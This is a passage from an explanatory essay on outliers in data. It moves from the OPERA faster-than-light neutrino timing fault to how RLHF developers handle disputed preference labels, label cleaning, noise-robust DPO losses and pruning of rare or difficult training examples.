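| 2006 | 40,995.5 |
| 2011, before reconnecting the cable | 41,068.6 |
| 2011, after reconnecting the cable | 40,994.1 |

The bad connection reduced the light reaching the underground receiver, which then took longer to respond. This made the underground clock about 73 nanoseconds late, so the neutrinos seemed to arrive early. The team also found that an oscillator in the clock ran slightly fast. This caused an error in the opposite direction, which could reach 74 nanoseconds depending on when a neutrino arrived within the clock's 0.6-second cycle. Physics Today's *CERN issues statement about OPERA neutrino result* (2012)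 reproduces CERN's announcement of both faults, made before further tests had established their combined effect.

After the loose cable was found in December 2011, researchers still had to establish whether it had been loose in 2009. *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up* (Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues, 2012) dated the fault using muons, which are particles produced by cosmic rays. Some muons travel almost horizontally through the mountain and cross both OPERA and another detector, LVD, about 160 metres away. The researchers compared the times at which the two detectors recorded 306 such muons between 2007 and 2012. They found that OPERA's clock had been off by 73 ± 9 nanoseconds from August 2008 to December 2011, but not before or afterwards. LVD could time a single muon only to within about 50 nanoseconds, but averaging many muons gave enough precision. The method did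 not depend on the neutrino beam or on the distance to CERN.

In their revised paper, Adam and colleagues corrected for both faults and found that the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 and a further uncertainty of about 8 from the equipment. This is compatible with the speed of light. CERN sent short bunches again in spring 2012, and *Opera Highlights* (2014) reports that the results agreed.

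The team could not have found the fault by looking for clusters within the neutrino data. They compared day with night, different seasons, and strong with weak beams, but a constant delay affects all of these equally. They needed data from before August 2008, and the two detectors had already recorded some muons by then. In principle, the team could have compared these with later muons before the announcement in September 2011, although muons were rare and the physicists had been collecting them for another purpose. Measuring the fibre at Gran Sasso again would have been simpler. The team continuously monitored the delay in a fibre at CERN from July 2011, but relied on measurements from 2006 and 2007 for the one at Gran Sasso.

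### How often an outlier is a discovery

People remember the outliers that became discoveries and forget most of those that turned out to be mistakes. The modern notes to Rayleigh's lecture say that following up such a discrepancy usually reveals only a flaw in one of the methods, and that the result is often not worth publishing. OPERA's cable fault is one of the few that became famous, because it had produced such a spectacular claim.

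Suppose scientists follow up 1,000 strange results, of which 990 are faults and 10 are discoveries. If all ten discoveries become famous but only five of the faults do, two-thirds of the famous cases are discoveries, compared with 1 percent of all cases. So we can't use the three cases above to estimate how likely the next outlier is to be a signal.

A laboratory can estimate for itself what usually causes its outliers if it logs every exclusion and what the follow-up found. If 190 of its last 200 excluded weighings were copying errors, 8 came from faulty balances and 2 from unusual samples, the next one is probably a copying error too. Unexplained cases need a separate count, because copying errors are easy to identify and would otherwise seem more common than they are. The log also gives a rough estimate of how often mistakes happen, which Stone's rejection rule requires and Glaisher thought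 nobody could determine.

Follow-up can be worthwhile even if it rarely leads to a discovery, since looking in a notebook may take only a few minutes. But because discoveries are rare, it makes sense to check the easiest explanations first, as Rayleigh did when he tested for oxygen and hydrogen before considering an unknown gas.

Even if discoveries are rare, the cases also show what can be lost when a deletion isn't recorded. Cavendish's residue was useful a century later because he had written down its size. The NASA team could return to its low readings because the software had only flagged them. If it had deleted them without a record, nobody could have measured the ozone of October 1983 again, whereas a chemist can often repeat a deleted weighing.

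## Deciding whether an odd preference label is an error or a disagreement

A developer who doubts a preference label could ask the same person to compare the two answers again, but few data sets include such repeats. Even a repeat would only partly settle whether the label is an error, because two people can read the same pair of answers carefully and prefer different ones, whereas a chemist's sample has one true weight.

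### From labels to a reward model

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical way of collecting labels. Three to five annotators read a prompt and two answers. Each picks one of six options, from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and gives a reason. They can reject both answers as invalid but can't declare a tie.

Developers usually fit the reward model with the same Bradley-Terry formula that Chatbot Arena uses for its rankings, except that each answer, not each language model, gets a score r. If a share p of the labels favours A over B, the best gap between their scores, meaning the one that makes the labels most probable, is

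r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

An even split gives a gap of 0, and 90 percent of labels favouring A gives a gap of ln 9, or 2.20. If every label favours A, no gap is best, because a larger one always fits better.

When developers train the language model on these scores, they add a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and keeps its answers varied. If the penalty has strength β, the ideal trained model's odds of giving A rather than B are the original odds multiplied by e^(gap/β).

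### One split, several explanations

Suppose 80 percent of the labels on one kind of question favour a brief answer, A, over a detailed one, B. The reward gap that best fits these labels is ln 4, or about 1.39.

If everyone prefers brief answers and a fifth of the labels are mistakes, this gap is too small, and deleting the labels for B is right. If a fifth of the people prefer detailed answers, the gap is correct, and deleting their labels makes it unbounded and removes their view from the data. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) points out that the losing answer's probability then approaches zero, however strong the penalty is. Real training stops before that point but still pushes the probability toward zero.

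Keeping the labels doesn't guarantee that the trained model will still express the view they record. If the model originally gives A and B equally often and β is 1, training makes A four times as likely as B. If β is 0.1, A becomes 4^10 times as likely, or about a million to one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls this concentration on a few high-scoring answers preference collapse.

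The counts are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell the cases apart. Either repeat labels or labels grouped by person can be used instead. The table assumes 100 annotators and adds a third explanation, that some of them click at random.

| Source of the labels for B | Same choice when asked twice | Ten questions of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A, and each label has a 20 percent chance of a slip | 68% | A typical person chooses B about twice |
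| 20 people prefer B, and nobody slips | 100% | 20 people always choose B, 80 never do |
| 40 people click at random, and the rest prefer A | 80% | 40 people choose B about five times, 60 never do |

A few repeats help a lot in such clear-cut cases. If slips were the sole cause, ten repeated comparisons would all agree only about 2 percent of the time. Real data will mix the three causes, so separating them takes more repeats.

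*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about who gave which label, no M-estimator (the family that includes Huber's estimator) can reliably recover how much preferences vary between people, even from unlimited data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that when annotators differ, comparisons of two answers cannot identify the mix of preferences, so annotators would have to rank three or more.

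### How often people agree with each other and with themselves

Cohen's kappa is the usual measure of agreement between annotators. It is 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. The weighted version used here counts large disagreements more heavily. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, calculated it for two data sets with all the individual labels included. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report it for more than 40,000 comparisons by over 6,400 annotators, but only after removing outlying labels.

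| Data | Labels included | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | All | 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2 ratings | All | 0.39 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | All | 0.49 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | After deletion | 0.88 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | After deletion | 0.89 |

Older projects reported agreement as simple percentages. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites about 63 percent agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and about 73 percent among OpenAI's labellers.

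The increase from 0.49 to 0.88 comes entirely from deletion. For each comparison, HelpSteer2-Preference kept the three most similar labels. It then dropped the comparison if those three differed by more than two points or if their average rounded to zero. For example, labels of −3, −1, 2 and 3 leave −1, 2 and 3, which differ by four points, so the comparison is dropped.

With five annotators, the two-point rule can never remove anything, because at least three must favour the same answer and labels on the same side differ by at most two points. Even if all five clicked at random, the three most similar labels would give a kappa above 0.8. The 0.88 is therefore weak evidence of anything, much as a standard deviation calculated after trimming is a poor guide to the spread of the original data. The raw figure of 0.49 is evidence that the annotators partly agreed. *The Consensus Trap* (2026)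 argues more generally that projects can raise their agreement scores by removing whoever disagrees.

The HelpSteer3-Preference team dropped comparisons with large disagreements, reasoning that either the task was "overly subjective" or annotators had missed something important. A developer needs to tell these explanations apart, but the rule deletes the comparison in both cases.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is one of the few studies to measure how often people agree with themselves. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and favoured the same answer in 51 of them, or 68 percent. If each person had a fixed preference and made errors independently each time, the error rate would have to be 20 percent. But some of the changes may have been to "about the same", an option on the study's scale, and people can also change their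 minds.

Agreement was 74 percent across 46 comparisons when the first choice had been "much better", and 59 percent across 29 comparisons when it had been "slightly better". The researchers therefore trained and tested their reward model on only the stronger labels, 291 of the 821. With so few comparisons, the difference between the two rates could easily be chance.

### Causes of disagreement

To find out why annotators disagree, Zhang and colleagues looked for comparisons in which annotators favoured different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. Such comparisons made up 39 percent of MultiPref and 24 percent of HelpSteer2. The researchers developed a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 examples in each data set, and three of the researchers then classified 50 more from each. An example could have several causes.

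| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Only the last row concerns facts that a careful annotator could check, and even there people may disagree about how much a mistake matters. Most of these disagreements therefore look like differences of taste or interpretation. However, the researchers had to infer the reasons for them, and their classifications agreed only moderately (kappa just under 0.6).

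People differ in what they judge to be safe. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. They removed 19 of these raters for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Speed is good evidence of carelessness because it doesn't depend on which answers a rater gives. Identical labels are weaker evidence, since a very permissive rater might sincerely find every conversation safe.

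The remaining 104 raters still disagreed often. A companion analysis, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), found that younger raters were more likely to call a conversation unsafe, and that the effect of ethnicity depended on gender and on how harmful the conversation was. The experts' label also differed from the crowd's majority label in 34 percent of conversations. In nearly all of these, the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe", so replacing the crowd's labels with the experts' would have produced a more cautious model. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere disagreement from error needs more work.

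Experts also disagree with each other. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of answers about mental health, traced their disagreements to different professional frameworks rather than demographic differences.

Making people choose one answer can also make them seem more opposed than they are. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark answers as acceptable or not. Three people judged three answers to each of 107 prompts. Asked when Malaysia became independent, people could reasonably accept 1957, when Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. For 79 percent of the prompts, at least two answers had majority support, so picking a single winner would discard at least one answer that most judges accepted.

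That percentage is less informative than it looks. The participants accepted 65 percent of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 percent of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that the discarded answers reflected coherent views. But the study still shows that an annotator can prefer A to B without objecting to B.

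### People without a settled preference

Some annotators label a response without having a preference, so the label is neither an error nor a disagreement. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no view. In one data set, an annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times, giving it scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

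Of 44 cases in which someone had rated identical content at least 15 points apart, 57 percent were classified as *non-attitudes*, where the person had no real preference, and 32 percent as preferences constructed on the spot. Another 9 percent looked like confusion about the task, and one case like a genuine but unsettled view. Because only inconsistent ratings were selected, these percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are in the whole data set.

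Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or downweighting non-attitudes, asking better questions where people construct preferences on the spot, correcting the task where it confuses people, and training on genuine preferences. This is Edgeworth's advice to choose the treatment by the cause, applied to opinions. They also warn that consistency checks can miss differences in how annotators interpret a question. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, they can both be perfectly consistent.

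Removing inconsistent annotators can shift the result. In a second data set, where 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were, the more consistent half gave ratings 13 points higher on average. Filtering out the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of the prompts. As with the clerk whose measuring rod was too short for tall employees, deletion is safe only if unreliability is unrelated to the answer being measured. Part of the link between consistency and high ratings may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. It is not yet known whether such filtering leads to better reward models.

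### Cleaning labels with reward models

Most developers have neither repeat labels nor annotators' identities, so they look for labels to which a reward model assigns a low probability. In *Secrets of RLHF*, Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference data. For about a quarter of the pairs, the answer the annotator had rejected received a higher average score from the models than the one the annotator had preferred.

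They then compared the labels with GPT-4's choices in groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with 96 percent of the labels that had the largest positive gaps, 54 percent of those with gaps near zero, and 16 percent of those with the most negative gaps. A reward model trained only on the lowest fifth did worse than guessing on the validation set, and flipping those labels improved its performance.

These results show that the flagged labels go against a pattern that the reward models and GPT-4 share, but not that the labels are mistakes. In the example with brief and detailed answers, a well-fitted ensemble gives every label for B a gap of −1.39, whether the label was a slip or came from someone who always wants more detail. If every question in a data set had this split, the ensemble would flag 20 percent of the labels even if nobody had made a mistake.

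The resulting "noise rates" also depend on the detector. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flags 39 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF, compared with the quarter above. Neither figure is comparable to Hampel's 1 to 10 percent for gross errors, because both include an unknown amount of honest disagreement.

Yeh and Li flagged a label when more than half of six public reward models scored the rejected answer above the chosen one. They tested both deleting and flipping the flagged labels. The table shows the average score from a separate reward model for the resulting language models' answers.

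| Data set | No cleaning | Delete flagged labels | Flip flagged labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Deletion beat flipping on all four data sets, and on three of them flipping was worse than doing nothing. Flipping also treats a sincere minority more harshly, because it records people as holding the opposite of their view. The test favours cleaning, though, if the reward model used for scoring has the same preferences as the committee. Yeh and Li acknowledge that cleaning may remove minority viewpoints.

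The benefit of filtering depends on the source of the labels. *WorldPM* (2025) reports that filtering forum votes with a reward model clearly helped with Quora data but helped much less with StackExchange data, probably because StackExchange already has stricter quality control.

### Noise-tolerant losses

Developers can also keep every label and change the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Much of this work builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model. Let L(A) be the ordinary loss for a label that favours A, and ε the assumed chance that a label is flipped. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected loss used in robust DPO:

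[(1 − ε) L(A) − ε L(B)] / (1 − 2ε)

The correction subtracts what flipped labels would contribute on average. It fails when ε reaches one half, because the labels then contain no information. *Label smoothing* instead treats each label as slightly uncertain, with a loss of (1 − α) L(A) + α L(B). The table applies both methods to the 80–20 split.

| Treatment | Effective share for A | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
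| Ordinary loss | 80% | 1.39 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 74% | 1.05 |
| Correction, ε = 0.1 | 87.5% | 1.95 |
| Correction, ε = 0.2 | 100% | Unbounded |
| Deleting the labels for B | 100% | Unbounded |

With ε at 0.2, the correction has the same effect as deleting the minority. A developer who chooses it because it keeps all the data has still assumed that everyone prefers A. Smoothing moves the gap the other way, which protects against overconfidence but understates how many people prefer A. The results depend on ε, which the developer cannot estimate from the counts, just as Stone's rejection rule depended on the mistake rate.

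*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares such methods after flipping 10 to 30 percent of the labels. The researchers compared each resulting model with one trained with ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels. Averaged over the flip rates, ordinary DPO on the flipped labels won 40.7 percent of comparisons, label smoothing 36.8 percent and the correction 45.3 percent, even though the researchers gave the last two the true flip rate. Their own method, which concentrates its corrections on the labels that seem least reliable, won between 53 and 55 percent. Since it beat training on unflipped labels, it may also have corrected mistakes in the original data, or helped for reasons unrelated to noise.

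*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) likewise lets the chance of a flip vary between examples, which is more realistic than a single rate because people make more mistakes on difficult comparisons. But an experiment with artificial flips tests only cases where the odd labels are errors. A method that restores flipped labels well might be just as good at reversing the labels of a minority who disagree.

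### Modelling people and groups

If the developer knows who gave each label, the model can represent the disagreement. A common approach, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, is to cluster annotators by demographics or by their choices and fit a reward model to each cluster. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) reverses the usual filter. It trains a minority group's reward model only on the labels where the group disagrees with a general reward model, about a third to a half of the group's data. In the example, it would keep the labels for B that a cleaning committee would delete.

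However, people within the same group also disagree. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated answers as 18 percent less toxic than women did. But agreement about toxicity was low within every gender, ethnic and political group they compared, between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale similar to kappa. Training one reward model per group would still average away most of the differences between individuals.

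They also found that training on all the ratings reduced toxicity by about 53 percent more than training on majority votes. This is evidence against discarding minority ratings, but it isn't conclusive, because keeping all the ratings also gave the models about three times as many training examples.

A reward model can also predict how divided people will be. Zhang and colleagues proposed one that gives each answer a mean score and a variance. On MultiPref, it scored 0.62 at telling divided comparisons from agreed ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored 0.46, and the two were equally good at predicting which answer people preferred. A score of 0.62 is far from reliable, but a developer could use the model to choose which comparisons to show to more people.

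### Choosing one policy

Someone defending majority filtering can point out that a chatbot has to either answer a dangerous question or refuse, even when annotators disagree about which it should do. Some labels are also careless, and a developer who kept them all would train the model partly on random clicks. Personal models aren't a complete solution either. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* warns that they could narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduces a data set designed to represent diverse preferences, does not recommend steering models towards every preference.

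These are good reasons for choosing a policy, but they don't justify calling the minority's labels noise. Whether to answer a dangerous question depends on values, and majority filtering treats disagreement about it as clerical error. The developer may still decide to follow the majority, or may decide that the model should refuse if even a fifth of people consider an answer unsafe. The developer can't apply the second policy if a cleaning program has already removed the minority's labels.

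In many disagreements, developers don't have to pick one side. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes models that present a range of reasonable answers, models that users can steer towards a perspective, and models whose answers match the distribution of views in a population. It adds that developers must state whose preferences count. When people disagree about whether answers should be brief or detailed, a chatbot can let the user choose.

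Evaluation can undermine such a policy. Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge pairs of answers from MultiPref, and it picked a winner in 76 percent of the pairs that strongly divided people and 73 percent of those on which people agreed. They recommend leaving divided comparisons out of general benchmarks. This is easier to defend than deleting the minority's labels, because it removes both sides of the disagreement without deciding which is right.

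## Pruning rare and difficult training examples

Pruning can remove an example even when its label is clearly correct. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a preference pair that asks for the sum of an eight-digit and a 15-digit number, and its label correctly favours the right answer over a wrong one. But the pair's difficulty score was close to the point where adding more examples began to make a seven-billion-parameter model worse. Deleting such pairs can raise a model's average score while weakening its arithmetic.

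### What each score mistakes for error

*Loss* measures how badly a model predicts the label. If m is the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one, the loss in DPO is

ln(1 + e^(−m))

The loss is 0.05 when m is 3, 0.69 when m is 0 and 3.05 when m is −3. A model can memorize its training examples, so Gao and colleagues score each pair with models that weren't trained on it. They split the data in half at random, train one model on each half and use it to score the other half. They do this for three random splits, which gives six models, and average the three losses for each pair.

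*Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (2023) reports that harder examples and noisier labels both raise the loss, so a filter based on loss alone removes hard examples with correct labels along with mislabelled ones. *Beyond Loss Values* (2026) separates the two groups by tracking the loss during training, which falls steadily for the hard examples and moves erratically for the mislabelled ones.

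The *reward margin* is m itself. An external margin comes from a separate reward model. An implicit margin comes from a model after DPO training and compares how much training raised the log-probability of each answer. A margin near zero often means the two answers are about equally good. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two ratings differ by less than one point in about half of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a popular set of about 61,000 pairs rated by language models. A negative margin may reflect a labeling error or a minority preference.

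*Disagreement between models* is the basis of a method by Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*. They turn each model's margin into a probability p that the label is right, and combine the probabilities:

P = (p₁ × p₂) / (p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂))

If two models each assign a probability of 0.9, the combined probability is 0.99, but if one assigns 0.9 and the other 0.1, it is 0.5. The formula assumes that the models err independently. Deng and colleagues found that implicit margins from two Llama models of different sizes agreed closely, so a second model from the same family adds little evidence. Disagreement can also mean that one model lacks information about the subject. On Anthropic's HH data, training on the pairs that a leading reward model scored highest worked slightly worse than training on random pairs.

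Outlier rules delete examples that are far from the others, whereas *DOG-DPO* (2026) keeps pairs that differ from one another and so removes mainly duplicates. Filters for web text often measure closeness to Wikipedia, books and news. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) found that one such filter favoured authors from cities and from areas with better education and more expensive homes. Word lists can have similar effects. *Data Caricatures* (2025) notes that the block list behind C4, a large collection of web text, removes a disproportionate amount of African American Language.

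*Estimated influence* works like Broderick and colleagues' influence scores, but with a target such as the loss on a validation set. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, use the approximation

influence = (gradient of the validation loss) · (gradient of the example's loss)

One way to score a training example is to take the dot product of its loss gradient and the gradient of the validation loss. A gradient lists how the loss changes as each of the model's parameters changes. The product is large when a training step on the example would also reduce the validation loss. If the validation set contains no text in a certain dialect, a good example in that dialect may get a low score.

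| Score | What looks suspect | What else it can flag |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | High loss on an unseen pair | Hard problems with correct labels |
| Reward margin | Margin near zero or negative | Close calls and minority preferences |
| Disagreement | Models give conflicting margins | Subjects that one model knows poorly |
| Distance | Few similar examples | Rare cases and unusual dialects |
| Influence | Little or negative effect on the target | Cases missing from the validation set |

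### Evidence that pruning helps

Gao and colleagues trained models on the easiest half of the pairs in UltraFeedback and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares their answers to 805 questions with GPT-4-Turbo's. Compared with training on all the pairs, the win rate rose from 12.5 to 28.9 percent for Mistral-7B and from 15.5 to 25.3 percent for Llama-3-8B. However, they had chosen to keep half after seeing results on the same 805 questions, though with a different judge. The gains on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, are therefore better evidence. The win rate there rose from 10.4 to 17.0 percent for Mistral-7B and from 15.9 to 24.1 percent for Llama-3-8B.

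Wrong labels do not seem to explain most of this decline. In a smaller data set, Gao and colleagues flipped the labels of the hardest 40 percent of pairs, and performance still declined when training reached them. If most of those labels had been wrong, flipping them should have helped. A minority of the labels may still be wrong, since two of the three hardest pairs they print look mislabelled.

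The improvement came with lower scores in mathematics. Mistral-7B scored 40.7 percent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, before preference training, 30.4 percent after ordinary DPO and 14.5 percent after training on the easiest half. Part of the drop occurred because the scoring program rejected correct answers written in a conversational format. Keeping 60 percent of the pairs instead of 50 raised the score to 28.6 percent. The other three models also did worse on GSM8K after pruning than with ordinary DPO, by 0.8 to 6.1 points.

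Comparing pruned data with random subsets of the same size can show whether the selection helped or the model simply needed less training, which a comparison with the full set can't. Deng and colleagues included such subsets, as did Zhang and colleagues, whose results are in the last two rows below. The figures are win rates in percent, and only those in the same row are comparable because the opponents differ between rows.

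| Model | Data | Kept | Random subset | Selected subset | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Reddit summaries | 2,000 pairs | 46.5 | 83.3 | 36.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Anthropic HH | 2,000 pairs | 84.3 | 90.3 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | UltraFeedback | 2,000 pairs | 82.9 | 91.7 | 81.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | UltraFeedback | 10% | 11.0 | 19.1 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | UltraFeedback | 64% | 74.8 | 84.0 | 77.6 |
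| Qwen3-8B | UltraFeedback | 64% | 61.5 | 67.3 | 61.4 |

Selection beat random removal in every row. But on the Reddit summaries, a random subset of 2,000 pairs also beat the full set by almost ten points, so a developer without the random baseline would have given the selection rule too much credit. On Anthropic HH, the full set did best.

Zhang and colleagues found that pairs with moderate influence were the best ones to keep. They divided 5,000 pairs into thirds by estimated influence and continued training on each third. The lowest third raised the loss on test pairs. The highest third lowered it at first but then led to overfitting, while the middle third lowered it steadily. Calculating exact influence for all 5,000 pairs took about ten hours with a one-billion-parameter model, so their practical method uses two scores that are faster to compute and keeps the pairs in the middle range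 of both. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on only the 36 percent of pairs this method had discarded, the model still beat its starting version in 64 percent of comparisons, so the discarded pairs, though less useful, were not mostly errors.

### Opposite rules and failed replications

If low-margin pairs were simply bad data, keeping only those should ruin a model. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, kept the 10 percent with the smallest implicit margins, and report that this beat the full data in more than 67.5 percent of their comparisons. Their argument is that DPO adjusts the model in proportion to

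1 / (1 + e^m)

which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.05 at a margin of 3. Pairs that the model already gets right by a wide margin therefore teach it little. The same formula approaches 1 for large negative margins, so a mislabelled pair has the strongest pull of all.

Qi and colleagues rank pairs by signed margin, so pairs with negative margins come first. Deng and colleagues had tested almost the same selection on UltraFeedback and got a win rate of 37 percent, against 83 percent for random pairs. Both groups used UltraFeedback, so the data set alone can't explain the conflict. They calculated the margins with different models, and Qi and colleagues normally adjust them for answer length. A developer should not assume that removing low-margin pairs will have the same effect with another scoring model.

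Pang and colleagues suggest that the problem may be the training method rather than the difficult pairs. DPO rewards a wider gap in probability between two answers, and when the answers are nearly alike, it can widen the gap while making both less probable. So they used DPO for the clear pairs, then trained the model to imitate the preferred answer in 7,387 pairs with small rating differences. With Llama-3-8B, their method had a raw win rate of 36.7 percent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 16.8 percent for ordinary DPO and 30.4 percent for the method of Gao and colleagues. But on Arena-Hard, its win rate was 16.6 percent, below ordinary DPO's 20.4 percent.

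They also tried Gao and colleagues' method on an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, where it won 1.1 percent of comparisons, compared with 20.3 percent for ordinary DPO. Deng and colleagues, using a different judge, measured about 23 percent for the same model before any further training. A fall to 1.1 percent looks more like a failed training run than the normal effect of removing difficult pairs, but it shows that the method needs retesting on each new model.

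Other results from 2026 are also mixed. *DOG-DPO* reports that training on 11.6 percent of the pairs gave results competitive with the full data on six safety benchmarks. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied online DPO, in which the model writes new answers during training and a judge labels some of them. Choosing pairs by the model's uncertainty gave no consistent advantage over choosing at random and took about 20 times as long per training cycle. With a weak judge, the win rate often passed 90 percent while accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than 10 points.

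Selection did prevent some failures in that study. With one of the judges, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points of benchmark accuracy when trained on random pairs (standard deviation 15.9), because some runs collapsed. When trained on selected pairs, it gained an average of 0.1 points (standard deviation 0.4). Comparing a single run of each method could have shown either a huge benefit or none.

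Earlier studies of instruction data, which pairs prompts with answers for a model to imitate, give another reason for caution. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) found that no selection method consistently beat the average of five random draws by more than one point. *Chasing Random* (2024) found that gains from selection did not carry over reliably to other data sets, budgets and benchmarks. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) found that many methods did worse than random selection when choosing large sets from large pools.

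### What rare examples contribute

The classic evidence against removing odd examples comes from image recognition. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define how far a model memorizes a training example as

P(correct on the example, if trained with it) − P(correct on the example, if trained without it)

An ordinary photograph of a cat scores near zero, because a model can learn to classify it from other cat photographs. To estimate this score for every image in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, they trained 2,000 models, each on a random 70 percent of the data. Each image was therefore in the training data of about 1,400 models and missing from that of about 600.

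About 32 percent of the images had a value of at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, whereas removing a random 32 percent lowered it by 2.6. The group contributed more to accuracy than average even though it included mislabelled images. Feldman and Zhang also found 1,298 test images, about 2.6 percent of the test set, whose accuracy depended heavily on a single training image. In most cases the two images looked alike.

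Their explanation is that many kinds of example are individually rare but common in total. Suppose a set of 10,000 examples contains 500 kinds that appear only once, and each makes up about one in 10,000 future inputs. Deleting those 500 examples removes the model's only examples of 5 percent of its future inputs. If another 100 one-off examples are mislabelled and the model can't distinguish them from the 500, memorizing all 600 will usually be better than memorizing none. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) adds that memorizing rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of them.

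This does not justify keeping every high-scoring example. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) trained image classifiers on successive slices of the data, ordered by the size of early prediction errors. Harder slices gave better results until they included the very hardest examples, where wrong labels are concentrated. *Influence Scores at Scale for Efficient Language Data Sampling* (2023) added wrong labels to a language dataset. Removing the hardest 5 to 10 percent of examples helped slightly when they were ranked by either of two scores, but with a third score, removing hard examples was worse than removing examples at random.

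### Effects on small groups

Average accuracy can hide a loss in one group. *DRoP* (2024) measured accuracy on the class that an image classifier recognizes worst. With the standard pruning methods it tested, this accuracy was generally highest when 80 to 90 percent of the data was kept. Its own method keeps more examples from classes that are difficult for the model and prunes at random within each class. With half of CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, this raised accuracy on the worst class from 35.8 to 45.4 percent but lowered average performance by just under 6 percent.

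*Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) found much less harm after removing 20 percent of ImageNet. With each of three pruning scores, accuracy on the 1,000 classes stayed close to its level before pruning, and the weakest classes lost very little. The two results are consistent if moderate pruning leaves enough examples of each class. However, both concern image classes with known labels. Few preference data sets record dialect or subject, so developers would have to identify those groups before they could balance the pruning across them.

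### Toxic text that made models easier to correct

Even examples that nobody wants a model to imitate can be useful. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on a constant amount of clean web text from C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0 to 25 percent in steps of five percentage points, and they trained each version twice.

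Training on more 4chan text made the models more toxic before any intervention, but also better at recognizing toxicity. Li and colleagues then used inference-time intervention, which finds the direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to toxicity and shifts the activations away from it as the model generates text. With this intervention, models trained on some 4chan text were less toxic than the model trained only on clean text, but the benefit reversed when the share of 4chan text was higher.

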